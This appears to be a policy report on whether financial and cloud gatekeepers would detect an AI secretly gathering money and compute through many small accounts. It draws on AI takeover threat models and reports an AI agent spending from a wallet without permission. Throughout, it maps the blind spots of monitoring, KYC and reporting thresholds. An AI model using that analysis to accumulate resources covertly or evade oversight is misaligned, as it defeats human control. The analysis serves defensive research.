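# Whether gatekeepers would detect an AI gathering resources through many small accounts and purchases

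## The question, the gatekeepers and what counts as detection

Anyone who wants to hold money, open accounts or rent computing power has to go through a gatekeeper, such as a bank, payment firm, online platform or cloud provider (a company that rents out computers over the internet). Most gatekeepers watch their customers for fraud and other crime. People who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about whether gatekeepers would also notice an AI system that gathered resources slowly, in small amounts and through many accounts.

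Suppose an AI system is running without its developer's knowledge and has to pay for the computers it runs on. It holds a thousand accounts, each under a different name, at several payment firms and cloud providers. Each account takes in a little money from online work and spends about $40 a month on computing, roughly what a student with a hobby project might spend. Nothing about any one account is odd, but together they spend $480,000 a year.

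### Why the answer matters

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the move from seeking power to getting it "non-trivial", because people may notice and intervene. A laboratory that noticed its system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet could easily shut the system down. Removing a system that had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world would be far harder. A system using a thousand inconspicuous accounts could progress from opening a wallet to copying itself worldwide without ever giving anyone cause to object.

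The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most confident case for the gatekeepers in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, but deny that power must rise with them. They would rather work on keeping capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power than on making arbitrarily powerful systems benign.

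Narayanan and Kapoor model their approach on the defence against phishing, the fraudulent emails that trick people into giving up passwords. Protection comes from spam filters, browser warnings, secure operating systems and staff training, which companies developed over decades against human criminals. Restricting who can write an email does little good. They expect similar defences to work against an AI with aims of its own, and write that institutional controls, including financial controls, already "create multiple layers of protection". AI also helps defenders, for instance by identifying coordinated influence operations on social media, a task much like recognising that one operator runs many accounts.

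The controls that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind surround "consequential decisions", but the thousand-account scheme is made up of transactions like a $40 purchase, none large enough to need anyone's approval. They also point out that a language model asked for a persuasive email cannot tell marketing from fraud, since the harm lies in how an attacker combines many innocent steps. A cloud provider looking at one small rental has the same problem. They could fairly answer that a provider sees millions of rentals while the model has only one email to go on, but that helps only if the provider compares the rentals.

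On the other side, Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems coordinate against humanity. He argues that they could win even if they were no smarter than people. On his figures, training the first human-level system takes about 10^30 computing operations and running one copy takes about 10^14 a second, so the computers that trained the system could run some 300 million copies for a year. The copies could earn money and rent more machines. He thinks the authorities could find the danger very hard to detect if human allies held the AIs' property.

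At the end of his appendix, he describes a quiet version, set in a cautious world that runs only a few AI systems. One of them breaks into enough servers to copy itself, recruits a few people, earns money and rents more server space. He writes that this "could all be done in difficult-to-detect ways", and that to an outsider it might look like a group of people renting servers for quantitative finance (trading by algorithm). He adds in a footnote that customers generally don't need to appear in person to rent server time from Amazon Web Services.

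The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already described such a period in his book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, sets out a takeover scenario in which a phase of "covert preparation" comes before any open move. During this phase, the AI makes a long-term plan, behaves well in public and, if it has to, escapes human control. Bostrom's AI, however, may have abilities that exceed those of the rest of civilisation combined, so no evidence about banks could settle whether they would catch it. Karnofsky's systems have roughly human skills, so the record of human schemes is relevant to them, and his claim, unlike Bostrom's, can be tested. He has not tested it himself. He calls the appendix speculative, expects some warning signs, and supports "difficult-to-detect" with the finance example but no evidence about what cloud providers or banks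 check.

Carlsmith sees merit in both positions. He expects a power-seeking system to face monitoring at financial institutions and compute clusters, among other places, and he expects defences to be better by then than they are today, partly because the defenders will have AI too. Large projects such as manufacturing also need infrastructure that people can see. But a more capable system can better forecast which attempts people will detect. Visible attempts may therefore become rarer whether or not systems have become safer, so a year with few of them would be poor evidence of safety. He asks how well a system can hide, "for how long and from whom".

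If gatekeepers would notice an AI gathering resources through many small accounts and purchases, governments can do a good deal of AI safety work by strengthening existing institutions. If they would not, safety depends more on alignment, the attempt to give AI systems the aims their developers intend. AI Futures' *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, takes the second view and disputes that control without alignment is enough. Both positions rely on claims about what banks, platforms and cloud providers would see, which neither side has measured.

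### What gatekeepers look for

The activity in question is low-profile accumulation: gathering resources in amounts that are each too small or too ordinary to draw attention. Two quantities describe it. Parallelism is the number of accounts or purchases over which an actor spreads its activity at one time, and patience is the length of time over which it is willing to spread it. If *n* accounts each gather an amount *s* per month for *t* months, the total is

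R = n × s × t.

To gather a total of R through n accounts over t months, each account has to gather only R/(nt) a month. A thousand accounts at $40 a month each reach $480,000 in one year. Two thousand accounts at $10 a month each reach the same sum in two years. Taking longer delays whatever the resources are for, and each extra account requires another application and adds a chance of a mistake.

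Gatekeepers use several kinds of checks that bear on resource gathering through many small accounts. A know-your-customer check verifies a customer's identity and purpose before or during the business relationship, so a thousand accounts would require a thousand verifications, at least where the gatekeeper carries them out. Institutions must also record or report transactions above an amount set by rule, called a reporting threshold. Splitting transactions to stay under a threshold is called structuring, which is itself an offence in many countries, but an account that never had more than $40 to spend has not obviously split anything. Banks can also consider more than amounts. A financial institution files a suspicious activity report with the authorities when a transaction or pattern looks unlawful.

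Other checks monitor behaviour. Anomaly detection flags an account that departs from its own history or from what similar accounts do. It works well on a stolen card that suddenly buys jewellery abroad, and less well on an account that has behaved the same way since it opened. Every such monitor also flags some innocent customers, and the share of innocent customers it flags is its false-alarm rate. A gatekeeper has to keep that rate low enough for its staff to work through the alerts, so it lets many small oddities pass.

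Bot detection uses technical and behavioural signals to judge whether software, rather than a person, is operating an account. Automation may be grounds for suspicion on a social network, but businesses routinely run their cloud accounts with scripts. A positive result at a cloud provider therefore does not distinguish an AI system pursuing its own ends from a company's nightly backup.

All these checks can work on one account at a time. Linkage means recognising that several accounts have the same operator. Pooled detection means testing the records of many accounts or institutions together. These two matter most for detecting the thousand-account scheme, because it is conspicuous only as a whole.

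### Five stages of detection

"Noticing" can mean anything from a line in a log file to a police raid. It helps to split it into five stages.

| Stage | What has happened | In the thousand-account case |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | A gatekeeper's systems hold an entry for the event | Every $40 payment sits in some firm's log |
| Flagged | A rule, a monitor or an employee has marked an account or payment for review | A few accounts set off alerts |
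| Linked to one operator | Somebody has recognised that several accounts belong together | An analyst finds that 300 of the accounts share an operator |
| Attributed to an AI | Somebody has established that the operator is an AI system, not a person or a gang using software | Investigators look for the person behind the accounts and find none |
| Stopped in time | Gatekeepers have cut the operator off before the resources have served their purpose | Firms close the accounts while most of the money is still in them |

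A scheme's accounts can be recorded and flagged, the first two stages of detection, without anyone linking them. Suppose that over a year one cloud provider's monitor flags twelve of the thousand accounts because their use of computing has jumped (the numbers are invented). The alerts reach different reviewers in different weeks, and each reviewer sees a paid bill and a plausible project. The reviewers clear seven accounts and suspend five, but nobody compares the twelve files. The provider recorded everything and all twelve alerts were correct, yet the suspended accounts made up only $200 of the operator's $40,000 in monthly spending. The provider will count the five suspensions as successes in its annual figures, so the number of closed accounts is little evidence of whether it links related accounts.

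The stages need not come in order. A firm that pools its records may link accounts that no monitor had flagged. A provider may close all thousand accounts as an ordinary fraud ring without learning that an AI was behind them. That is enough to deal with the immediate danger, but the system may still be running elsewhere, and no other gatekeeper knows to look for it. Investigators may also work out everything correctly, including which model was involved, but only a year after the operator has used up the computing time.

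### Why the evidence is indirect

By mid-October 2026 nobody had publicly confirmed a case of an AI system covertly building up money or computing power over a sustained period. Known incidents are briefer. In one, on 26 June 2026, an OpenAI research model paid for a software test with nearly worthless tokens from a wallet it had no permission to use, as Grigera Naón reported in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (2026). OpenAI discovered this 91 days later, according to *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*, in Tom's Guide.

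The absence of a confirmed case is weak evidence about gatekeepers, because a case is confirmed only when someone attributes it to an AI. Suppose that *k* systems had tried, and that each attempt independently had a chance *d* of becoming public as the work of an AI. The chance of seeing no case at all is (1 − d)^k. With no attempts, that chance is 100 per cent, however good the gatekeepers are. With three attempts and a *d* of one in ten, it is still 73 per cent. With fifty attempts it falls to about half a per cent, so the absence of cases would be stronger evidence if we knew that fifty systems had tried, but nobody knows how many have.

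This report therefore has to rely on other kinds of evidence. Laws and company documents describe what gatekeepers must record and what they say they check, but not how often these rules and checks catch anyone. Probability theory can show how the chance of detection changes as the number of accounts and months grows, but only if we know how likely a gatekeeper is to flag a single account, and firms have little reason to publish that number. Investigators can pose as customers and count how many gatekeepers serve them. This measures the initial check on new customers well, but a test would have to run for years, across hundreds of accounts, to show much about whether gatekeepers notice slow accumulation or connect related accounts.

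Spread-out schemes by human criminals come closest to the thousand accounts in size and duration. We know about most of these schemes because someone eventually caught them, so they are better evidence of how such schemes fail than of how often they fail. Researchers also estimate how much crime goes undetected, but those estimates depend on assumptions about cases nobody saw.

Reports of AI incidents have the same bias. Narayanan and Kapoor, though confident in institutions, complain of "a striking dearth of knowledge" about how threat actors actually use AI. They note that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures and harms, draws its entries from news reports and therefore shares the press's selection bias. It would not include a thousand accounts that each spent $40 a month and set off no alarm.

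## What banks and payment firms report and flag

Banks and payment firms would record every payment the thousand accounts made. Someone could notice these payments because American firms report cash transactions above a fixed amount, report transactions they find suspicious, and run software that searches payments for unusual patterns. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, under the Bank Secrecy Act. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), firms filed 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions that year and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports. Most of these reports therefore concern cash, which an AI system working online would have no reason to use.

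### Fixed thresholds

A bank, casino or money services business (such as a money transmitter or currency exchange) must file a currency transaction report when a customer pays in or takes out a total of more than $10,000 in cash in one business day, even if nothing looks suspicious. The report gives FinCEN the names, addresses and identification numbers of the people involved. The Treasury introduced the limit in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. An adjusted limit would have been about $72,880 in 2023, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office.

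Since 1987 firms have also had to aggregate transactions. If someone deposits $6,000 at one branch in the morning and $5,000 at another in the afternoon, the bank must treat the two as a single $11,000 deposit if it knows that the same person made both or benefits from both. Banks differ in when they identify the person handing over the cash. Some that GAO heard about do so at every transaction, one large bank starts at $500, and three other large banks collect nothing on that person below $10,000. A bank with a $10,000 threshold can still add up the deposits in one customer's account, but it could easily miss one courier paying into ten customers' accounts.

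Aggregation links transactions, but only cash transactions at one firm on one day. IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026), which contains figures from the US tax authority's criminal investigators, gives a median of a little over $12,000 for the cash reports in their cases. Most of the investigations with a cash report on the main suspect had at least one in which a bank had combined several smaller transactions. So the rule does catch modest sums when a bank knows whose they are.

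Currency transaction reports cover cash, so they have almost no bearing on an actor who uses only electronic payments. An account that receives income by bank transfer and pays its cloud bill by card never triggers one, whether it spends $40 a month or $4 million. Cash would matter only if the AI had human helpers to handle it.

American firms must keep records of wire transfers of $3,000 or more and, under the Travel Rule, pass the customer's details on to the next institution. These rules don't require firms to report the transfers to the authorities, so investigators see the details only if they ask for them. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, lets countries relax the checks on cross-border transfers of up to 1,000 dollars or euros, and EU law sets a similar threshold at €1,000. A $40 payment is far below all of these thresholds.

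Two American regulators, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve, proposed lowering the record-keeping limit for some cross-border transfers to $250. They withdrew the plan in November 2026, and both $3,000 limits remain, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026). *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* (Keely, 2026) reports that the proposal was six years old and would also have covered cryptocurrency. Even a $250 limit would have been too high to cover the payments in the example.

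The authorities can lower the reporting threshold in a particular area when they suspect a particular crime. Between March and September 2026, money services businesses in listed areas near the Mexican border had to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more, according to the regulation tracker PolicyRisk. An earlier order had set the threshold at $200. Such orders require the authorities to know which area to target, and thousands of small online accounts are not concentrated in one area.

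In the US, lawmakers of both parties urged FinCEN's director in July 2026 to raise the $10,000 threshold (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties to raise AML*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that his department was working on it. He described a mix of higher thresholds and "giving credit to institutions for the duration that they have known their clients" (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*), but did not explain how the credit would work. If it meant lighter reporting on old accounts, it would favour anyone who opened accounts and kept them quiet for long enough.

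### Suspicion, and the suspicion of avoidance

Congress authorised the Treasury in 1992 to require firms to file a report whenever they suspect a crime. To decide whether to file one of these suspicious activity reports, an employee compares a transaction with everything the firm knows about the customer, including their stated occupation, their usual counterparties and the explanation they gave when asked. The decision doesn't depend on a fixed list of facts, so these reports are much more flexible than the cash rule.

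Banks and payment firms can also flag small sums. FinCEN analysed reports of suspected human smuggling, and the law firm Orrick (2026) summarised the results. Banks and similar deposit-taking institutions filed only about 3 per cent of the reports but accounted for 61 per cent of the money, roughly $3 billion. The other filers, mainly money services businesses, filed about 97 per cent of the reports, typically about much smaller amounts. In 59 per cent of their reports, money services businesses said they could not verify any relationship between sender and recipient. Other signs were transfers along known migration routes and heavy cash activity near the border.

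This is good evidence that firms can detect small payments. The firms noticed them because of who was paying whom, and where. But they knew what smuggling payments look like, partly because FinCEN publishes descriptions of the patterns it wants reported. It lists twelve such publications for fiscal 2025, on subjects from fentanyl to Iranian oil. The closest to this question is an alert about fraudsters who use deepfakes, AI-generated images or recordings of people, against financial institutions. None covers software that holds accounts for its own purposes. And if an account is paid by a well-known freelancing site and pays a well-known cloud provider, any reviewer would recognise its counterparties.

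Structuring means splitting up cash deposits to avoid the report that banks must file on large ones. If a person deposits $30,000 in cash in amounts just below $10,000, the deposits escape that report, but the bank must report the pattern as suspicious. Structuring is a crime under American law, even if the money was honestly earned.

Firms recorded more than 900,000 instances of structuring in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023, according to GAO, and law enforcement agencies opened structuring reports through FinCEN's portal more than 450,000 times a year from 2019 to 2022. Many officials told GAO that criminals know about the cash reporting rule and change their behaviour to avoid it, and that this makes them easier to catch by other means.

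Structuring law probably would not apply to the thousand accounts. Splitting looks suspicious when the pieces are just under a limit and an innocent customer would have made one large transaction. The $40 payments are electronic and far below $3,000, so the customer has no reporting or record-keeping limit to evade. The scheme may still be illegal, for instance if the account names are false, but a bank would need some other reason to suspect it.

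Suspicious activity reports also have minimum amounts. According to PYMNTS, the minimum for a bank is $5,000 or $25,000, depending on the suspected offence and whether the bank can identify a suspect, with no minimum when the suspect is an insider. The minimum for money transmitters is $2,000. Each account in the example spends $480 a year, so a bank would have to do the hard part, linking eleven accounts, before their combined yearly spending passed $5,000 and it had a duty to report. It may report smaller sums voluntarily.

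The bank also does not know who really controls a company. It must verify the identity of anyone who owns 25 per cent or more of the company and of one person who manages it. National Law Review's *FinCEN’s Proposed CDD Rule* points out that verifying that a person exists is different from establishing that this person controls the company. The bank may rely on what the customer says about ownership unless it has reason to doubt it, so a real person who lends their name to an AI system would satisfy the check. The bank also sees only that money went to a cloud provider, not what the rented computer did.

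When FinCEN proposed new rules for anti-money-laundering programmes in April 2026, it conceded that no firm can find and report every suspicious payment passing through it (quoted in JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*). Under the proposal, regulators would generally take serious action against a bank with an established programme only for "significant or systemic failures", which would be unlikely to include missing a thousand small accounts.

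### Automated monitoring

Large banks have too many transactions for employees to check by hand, so they screen them with software rules, which they call scenarios. When a transaction or series of transactions meets a rule's conditions, the software produces an alert. An analyst then either closes the alert or passes it on for investigation, which may end in a suspicious activity report. Payment firms and card issuers use similar systems, some of which act within the second or so that a card purchase takes.

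The checks differ mainly in what they compare a payment with.

| Check | Data it uses | What it compares them with | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount and speed rule | Sums and dates over a few days or weeks | A fixed limit, such as $10,000 in five days | Activity that is always small and slow |
| Own-history check | The account's past behaviour | The same account in earlier months | An account that has behaved the same way since it opened |
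| Peer comparison | The customer's type and activity | Customers of the same type | Anything typical of that type |
| Card-fraud score | The purchase, merchant, place and device | The cardholder's habits and past cases of fraud | A purchase that the account's real operator makes |

A card-fraud score estimates the chance that someone other than the cardholder is using the card. The software learns to tell the difference largely from charges that cardholders disputed. If an AI system opened the account and spends the money in it, nobody will dispute the charges. The score will correctly be low, because the card has not been stolen.

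Complaints also matter for payments not made by card. FinCEN's Rapid Response Program works with its counterparts abroad to help victims of online fraud recover their money. FinCEN says victims and their banks reported $362.6 million to the program in fiscal 2025, and its partners froze $182.2 million, about half. Financial firms and authorities can therefore move fast when a victim tells them which payment to look for. How the thousand accounts earn their money may matter more than how thinly they spread it, because fraud creates victims with a reason to call their bank and honest online work does not.

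Banks could also make their rules more sensitive, but that would produce more false alarms. It is hard to establish how many they already have, because FinCEN publishes the number of reports but not the number of alerts that analysts reviewed and closed. FinCEN's figures therefore can't be used to calculate the share of alerts that were false or the false-alarm rate. Orrick (2026) reported that in June 2026 House Republicans put the yearly cost of complying with the Bank Secrecy Act at $59 billion and complained that banks spend it on limiting their liability, not on finding criminals. A bank under that cost pressure has little reason to want alerts about $40 payments.

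The standard way for a bank to find out what a rule misses is to lower the limit in a test, read the cases just below the old limit and count how many it should have reported. This works well for a limit set slightly too high, but it would not help with the thousand accounts, which are nowhere near any limit.

### What TD Bank did not monitor

Monitoring software can flag a payment only if the payment passes through it. At TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States, the automated monitoring system left out 92 per cent of transactions by number and 74 per cent by value between January 2018 and April 2024. It missed more than 14.6 billion transactions worth over $18.3 trillion. These figures come from the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank accepted when it pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to launder money.

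After about 2011, the bank chose not to monitor domestic transfers through the automated clearing house (the network that carries American wages and bill payments), most cheques, or transfers between accounts at the bank. Employees proposed monitoring these transactions in 2012, 2019 and 2020, without success. According to official figures, the average unmonitored transaction was worth about $1,250, compared with about $5,000 for the average monitored one. The unmonitored transactions were thus mainly smaller, routine electronic payments, the kind an AI would use to gather resources without drawing attention.

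The system applied outdated rules to the payments it did examine. From 2014 to late 2022 the bank added no new scenarios and removed at least nine. It had none for changes in a customer's own behaviour, which the Department of Justice calls a standard indicator of suspicious activity. It applied the same limits to a sole trader as to a Fortune 500 company. Between 2018 and 2022 it tested the limits of only one of its roughly forty scenarios. In 2019 a consultant found that old settings were producing so many alerts that staff had trouble concentrating on risky customers. The bank could have too many alerts and still do too little monitoring because the alerts were poorly targeted.

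The bank also had rules for monitoring Zelle, a service for sending money between individuals, that could catch almost nothing. In August 2020 it added Zelle payments to two monitoring scenarios written for wire transfers, which flagged deposits above $10,000 or transfers above $9,000 within five days. But a personal customer could send no more than $10,000 through Zelle in thirty days, so the scenarios looked for activity that, in the department's words, "effectively could not occur through Zelle". A year later the bank's executives told their regulator that they were monitoring Zelle with scenarios, which was literally true but misleading.

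Much more conspicuous schemes also got through. Da Ying Sze and his associates moved about $474 million through the bank, sometimes depositing more than a million dollars in cash in a day. The bank recorded and flagged his accounts, but nobody stopped them. It filed cash reports on the deposits, but in over 500 of them it failed to name him as the person making the transaction. Branch staff knew something was wrong; one store manager told another to "shut this down LOL". Internal reports listed his companies as extreme outliers, but the executive who received them did not read them carefully.

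Linking accounts does little good if nobody is responsible for acting on the link. In another scheme, five shell companies moved about $123 million. The bank knew from the start that they were connected, because they shared signatories, but it filed no suspicious activity report until the police alerted it 13 months later. By then, nearly $120 million had gone through.

TD Bank may not be typical of other banks. Prosecutors treated its failures as wilful, and the settlement included $1.8 billion in penalties from the Department of Justice alone. Sze said that he had tried many banks and that TD was by far the most permissive, which suggests that others were harder for him to use. But an actor with a thousand accounts can also end up at whichever bank has the weakest checks. Regulators had fined TD over its monitoring in 2013, and the largest gap lasted another decade. Without comparable figures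 for other banks, it would be rash to assume either that they monitor only 8 per cent of their transactions or that they monitor nearly all of them.

A better bank would have caught Sze, whose deposits were plainly suspicious, but it might not catch the thousand accounts. Even if a bank screens every $40 payment, its rules flag only those that look suspicious.

### What happens to the reports

Filing a report adds an entry to a database that 464 federal, state and local agencies can search, but does not freeze an account or start an investigation. GAO found that firms filed about 167 million currency transaction reports between fiscal 2014 and 2023, and that law enforcement had opened about 5.4 per cent of them through FinCEN's portal by the end of that period. Some agencies also download the data into their own systems. Through the portal and these downloads combined, agencies opened fewer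 than 3 per cent of the ten years' reports during 2023.

These percentages are rough because an investigator can download 5,000 reports at once without reading any, and can also read the main details in a list of search results without opening a report. The share rises little with time. Agencies had opened 5.7 per cent of reports within three years of filing and 7.6 per cent of the oldest ones within nine. One would expect a low share, since cash reports mostly describe lawful business. The same share should not be assumed for suspicious activity reports, which investigators use more.

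Few investigations begin with a report. According to the IRS, 88.6 per cent of the investigations its criminal division opened in fiscal 2025 had at least one report on the main suspect, but only 11.7 per cent began from one. About one investigation in ten began from a suspicious activity report, and about one in a hundred from a cash report. In earlier years, cash reports led to about 35 tax cases a year, according to GAO, when firms were filing some 18 million reports annually. Other agencies also start cases from cash reports, but few track how many.

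Defenders of the banks reply that this is the wrong way to judge an archive, because nobody can tell in advance which of 20 million cash reports will matter. When the police have a suspect, they can look up the name and find accounts, addresses and associates that would otherwise take months to trace. Agencies searched FinCEN's data more than 63.9 million times in fiscal 2025. GAO estimates from a survey that 47 per cent of agencies with direct access check cash reports as a standard step in every investigation or prosecution. Guy Ficco, the head of the tax authority's investigators, calls the reports "essential puzzle pieces" in CPA Practice Advisor's *Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations*.

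I find no reason to doubt this.

The archive is useful even though only a low share of reports are opened. Ficco also says the data are "often the first signal that something isn't right". That is harder to reconcile with his own division's figure of 11.7 per cent, unless the signal often sat in the database until an investigation began for another reason.

Searching archived reports would help least with the thousand accounts, because a search has to start from a name, an account number or some other detail. Authorities also need such a detail when they question banks directly. In fiscal 2025 they sent 1,065 requests naming 6,883 subjects, and financial institutions found 64,259 matches, according to FinCEN. An investigator who searched for one of the thousand account holders would find that person's account and no others. FinCEN's database would probably hold nothing on most of them, since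 no payment had been large or strange enough to report. The firms' own payment records would be far more complete, and an investigator who had seized a list of the accounts could use them to reconstruct where the money went. Getting the list would require a firm to compare accounts or share what it knows with other firms.

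## What online platforms and cloud providers check

Banks judge a customer mainly by payments. Online platforms and cloud providers can also see the customer's device, network and minute-to-minute activity, so they have more information for comparing accounts if they choose to. They collect some of this information when an account opens and the rest while the account is in use.

### Opening an account

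Almost every online service asks for an email address and sends a message to it. A reply shows little more than that the applicant can read mail at that address, because email accounts are free and one person can hold many. *SecuritySnack* (2026), from the security company DomainTools, calls the fraud prevention of major email providers "notoriously lax" and says that fraudulent addresses then help people open fraudulent accounts at other services.

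Many platforms also text a code to a phone number. Numbers cost money, so this check adds to the cost of each account. A platform can refuse a number already used on other accounts. A payment card serves a similar purpose. When the platform confirms the card with its issuer, it usually learns that a bank has accepted the cardholder as a customer, and so it relies on the bank's know-your-customer check.

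Some services require an identity document and a face match. Software inspects the document for signs of forgery, compares its photograph with a new picture or video of the applicant, and checks for signs that the camera is filming a live face. If the firm keeps the results, it can also notice the same face on two applications under different names. A pass shows that a real person took part in opening the account, but not who runs it afterward. Someone who opens an account in their own name for an AI system to use would therefore pass, as they would at a bank.

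Firms hesitate to demand all this from everyone because honest customers give up halfway. The Integrity Institute's *Fraudulent advertising and account integrity*, an independent report published by the British regulator Ofcom, draws on interviews with people who have run such checks and concludes that verification and a second proof at login can greatly reduce unauthorised access, with some friction for legitimate users. Unauthorised access means breaking into somebody else's account, so this finding does not cover an AI system that opened a thousand accounts itself and is the authorised user of each.

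### Watching an account in use

When a browser or app connects, the platform can read details such as the screen size, operating system, language and graphics hardware. Together these form a device fingerprint, which is often rare enough for the platform to recognise the machine when it returns. Automated browsers sometimes have combinations of details that no ordinary computer has. The network address also gives a rough location and shows whether the connection comes from a home, a mobile network or a data centre.

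Platforms also look for evidence in how an account behaves. They measure timing and navigation because people pause, mistype, scroll past what they wanted and sleep at night, while a simple script goes straight to the right button at any hour. They also examine what the account posts and buys.

Most of these signals can help with two separate judgements: whether software is operating an account, and whether several accounts share an operator.

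| Signal | Evidence of software | Evidence of a shared operator | Does a small account escape it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, telephone number or card | Weak | The same detail on several accounts | No, if the service requires it |
| Identity document and face match | A forged document or artificial face | The same face or document under several names | Sometimes, since some firms ask only for larger or riskier accounts |
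| Device and network | An unusual browser or a data-centre address | A rare fingerprint or address that recurs | No |
| Timing and navigation | Very regular or very fast actions | Accounts that act in step | Partly, since a little-used account leaves little to measure |
| Spending | Weak | A common source or recipient of money | Often, if the rule looks for large or sudden sums |
| Content | Repetitive or mechanical text | Shared wording, images or links | Partly, since some accounts post almost nothing |

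Checks at account opening cause the most trouble for an operator that uses many accounts at once, because it has to pass them again for each account. Making each account smaller doesn't help, and working more slowly helps little unless the operator reuses existing accounts instead of opening new ones.

The content of posts has probably become a weaker signal that accounts are fake. Investigators used to find many groups of fake accounts because they all posted the same sentences, but a language model can write different sentences for each account. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* mentions a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to run automated conversations. Researchers found that network, so varying the text doesn't guarantee that accounts will go unnoticed, but nobody knows how many similar networks they missed.

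### Why a shared operator matters more than software

Bot detection developed on websites that expected human users. A platform could show visitors a puzzle that was easy for people and hard for programs, and block those who failed. This also stopped many operators of multiple accounts, because they needed software to run so many.

Cloud providers have never been able to block all software, because scripted accounts are normal there. Shops and other websites are losing that option as customers let AI agents browse and buy for them. A shop that blocks all software now turns away paying customers, but once it admits software, a bot test does little to separate abusive accounts from legitimate ones.

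Checking whether accounts share an operator remains useful even when bot detection no longer works. A thousand accounts, each under a different name but run by one operator, would still be strange whether that operator was a gang, a script or an AI.

Linking accounts by shared details also produces false alarms. Students in one hall of residence share a network address, and a marketing agency may legitimately run accounts for fifty clients. AI agents are likely to make this worse. A thousand honest customers who used the same commercial agent might connect from the same data centre, with nearly identical browsers and habits, and look much like one operator with a thousand accounts. To tell these cases apart, the platform would need details that the agent's maker does not control, such as who pays. Platforms can search all their accounts for suspicious groups that share such details, but if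 one operator's thousand accounts were spread over several firms, each firm would see only the accounts it hosts.

### What cloud providers notice

Cloud providers set quotas on the number and type of machines a new account can run, and the starting quota for powerful AI chips is often zero. A customer who wants more has to ask, and may have to explain the purpose or build up a record of paid bills. These limits protect the provider against stolen cards and unpaid invoices. They would make it hard to rent hundreds of chips through one new account, but an account that spends $40 a month on ordinary machines would rarely reach them.

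Providers also offer alerts that compare an account's spending with a budget or with its past spending, and warn when it jumps. This catches many thieves who break into a company's account and start expensive machines. However, the warning normally goes to the customer, who is assumed to be the victim. In the thousand-account scheme the AI system is the customer, so the warning would go to the AI itself.

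Cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn coins by doing repetitive calculations, is easier to recognise. Mining machines tend to run at full load without a break and exchange a distinctive kind of traffic with known servers. Security software can spot that traffic from even a very small machine, so an AI system that mined to fund itself might be detected. But one that rented computers to run copies of itself would look like any other customer running a language model, and providers sell a great deal of computing for that purpose.

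A legal duty to verify customers could make up for some of this, since it would apply before any machine started. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would have required American providers of rented computing and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers. According to Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024), the proposal covered even free and trial offerings, so it would have applied to small accounts too.

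The department appears not to have finalized that proposal, though the evidence is thin. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a blog post from a company with a commercial interest in identity checks, refers to events of January 2026 and treats the final rule as still to come. It adds that providers would have a year to comply once the rule appeared.

The department did issue a different rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS 2026) wants to stop companies in China and other restricted countries from renting advanced American chips that they may not import. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that gives such companies more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance", the bureau's measure of the computing power of a group of chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote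 Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports an estimate that this limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

The thousand accounts would fall far short of the threshold. Their combined $40,000 a month would keep about 27 such chips running, assuming each rents for $2 an hour. The accounts would also count only if they belonged to companies from the listed countries.

Unlike most cloud checks, the rule adds up the computing power that all covered companies receive, either at one data centre or across "linked data centers" that share their work, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes. A data centre therefore has to know where its customers, large and small, have their headquarters and who owns them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the bureau expects exporters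 to keep records of these checks and to treat a data centre's failure to provide enough information as a red flag. But the data centre groups its customers by country, so it need not find out whether fifty small customers from countries the rule doesn't cover have the same operator.

The rule may also change. The bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the bureau has the legal authority for every part of the rule. The bureau had previously advised that export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, and Congress has not passed the bill that would have extended them. In early December 2026, US law imposed a duty aimed at large-scale use by companies from particular countries, but apparently no general duty to verify everyone who rents a computer.

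### What Meta's figures measure

Meta acted against 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth, according to its *Report March 2026* (2026), submitted under a European code on disinformation. Meta estimated that fake accounts made up about 4 per cent of Facebook's daily active people in the third quarter and 5 per cent in the fourth. If Facebook has roughly two billion daily users, 5 per cent is about 100 million accounts.

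Meta's removals and its estimate of the remaining fake accounts thus rose together. The number of removals depends on how many fake accounts people try to create and on how well Meta finds them. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* says that the company detects millions of fake accounts a day, often within minutes of their creation, and blocks millions of other attempts that it leaves out of the count.

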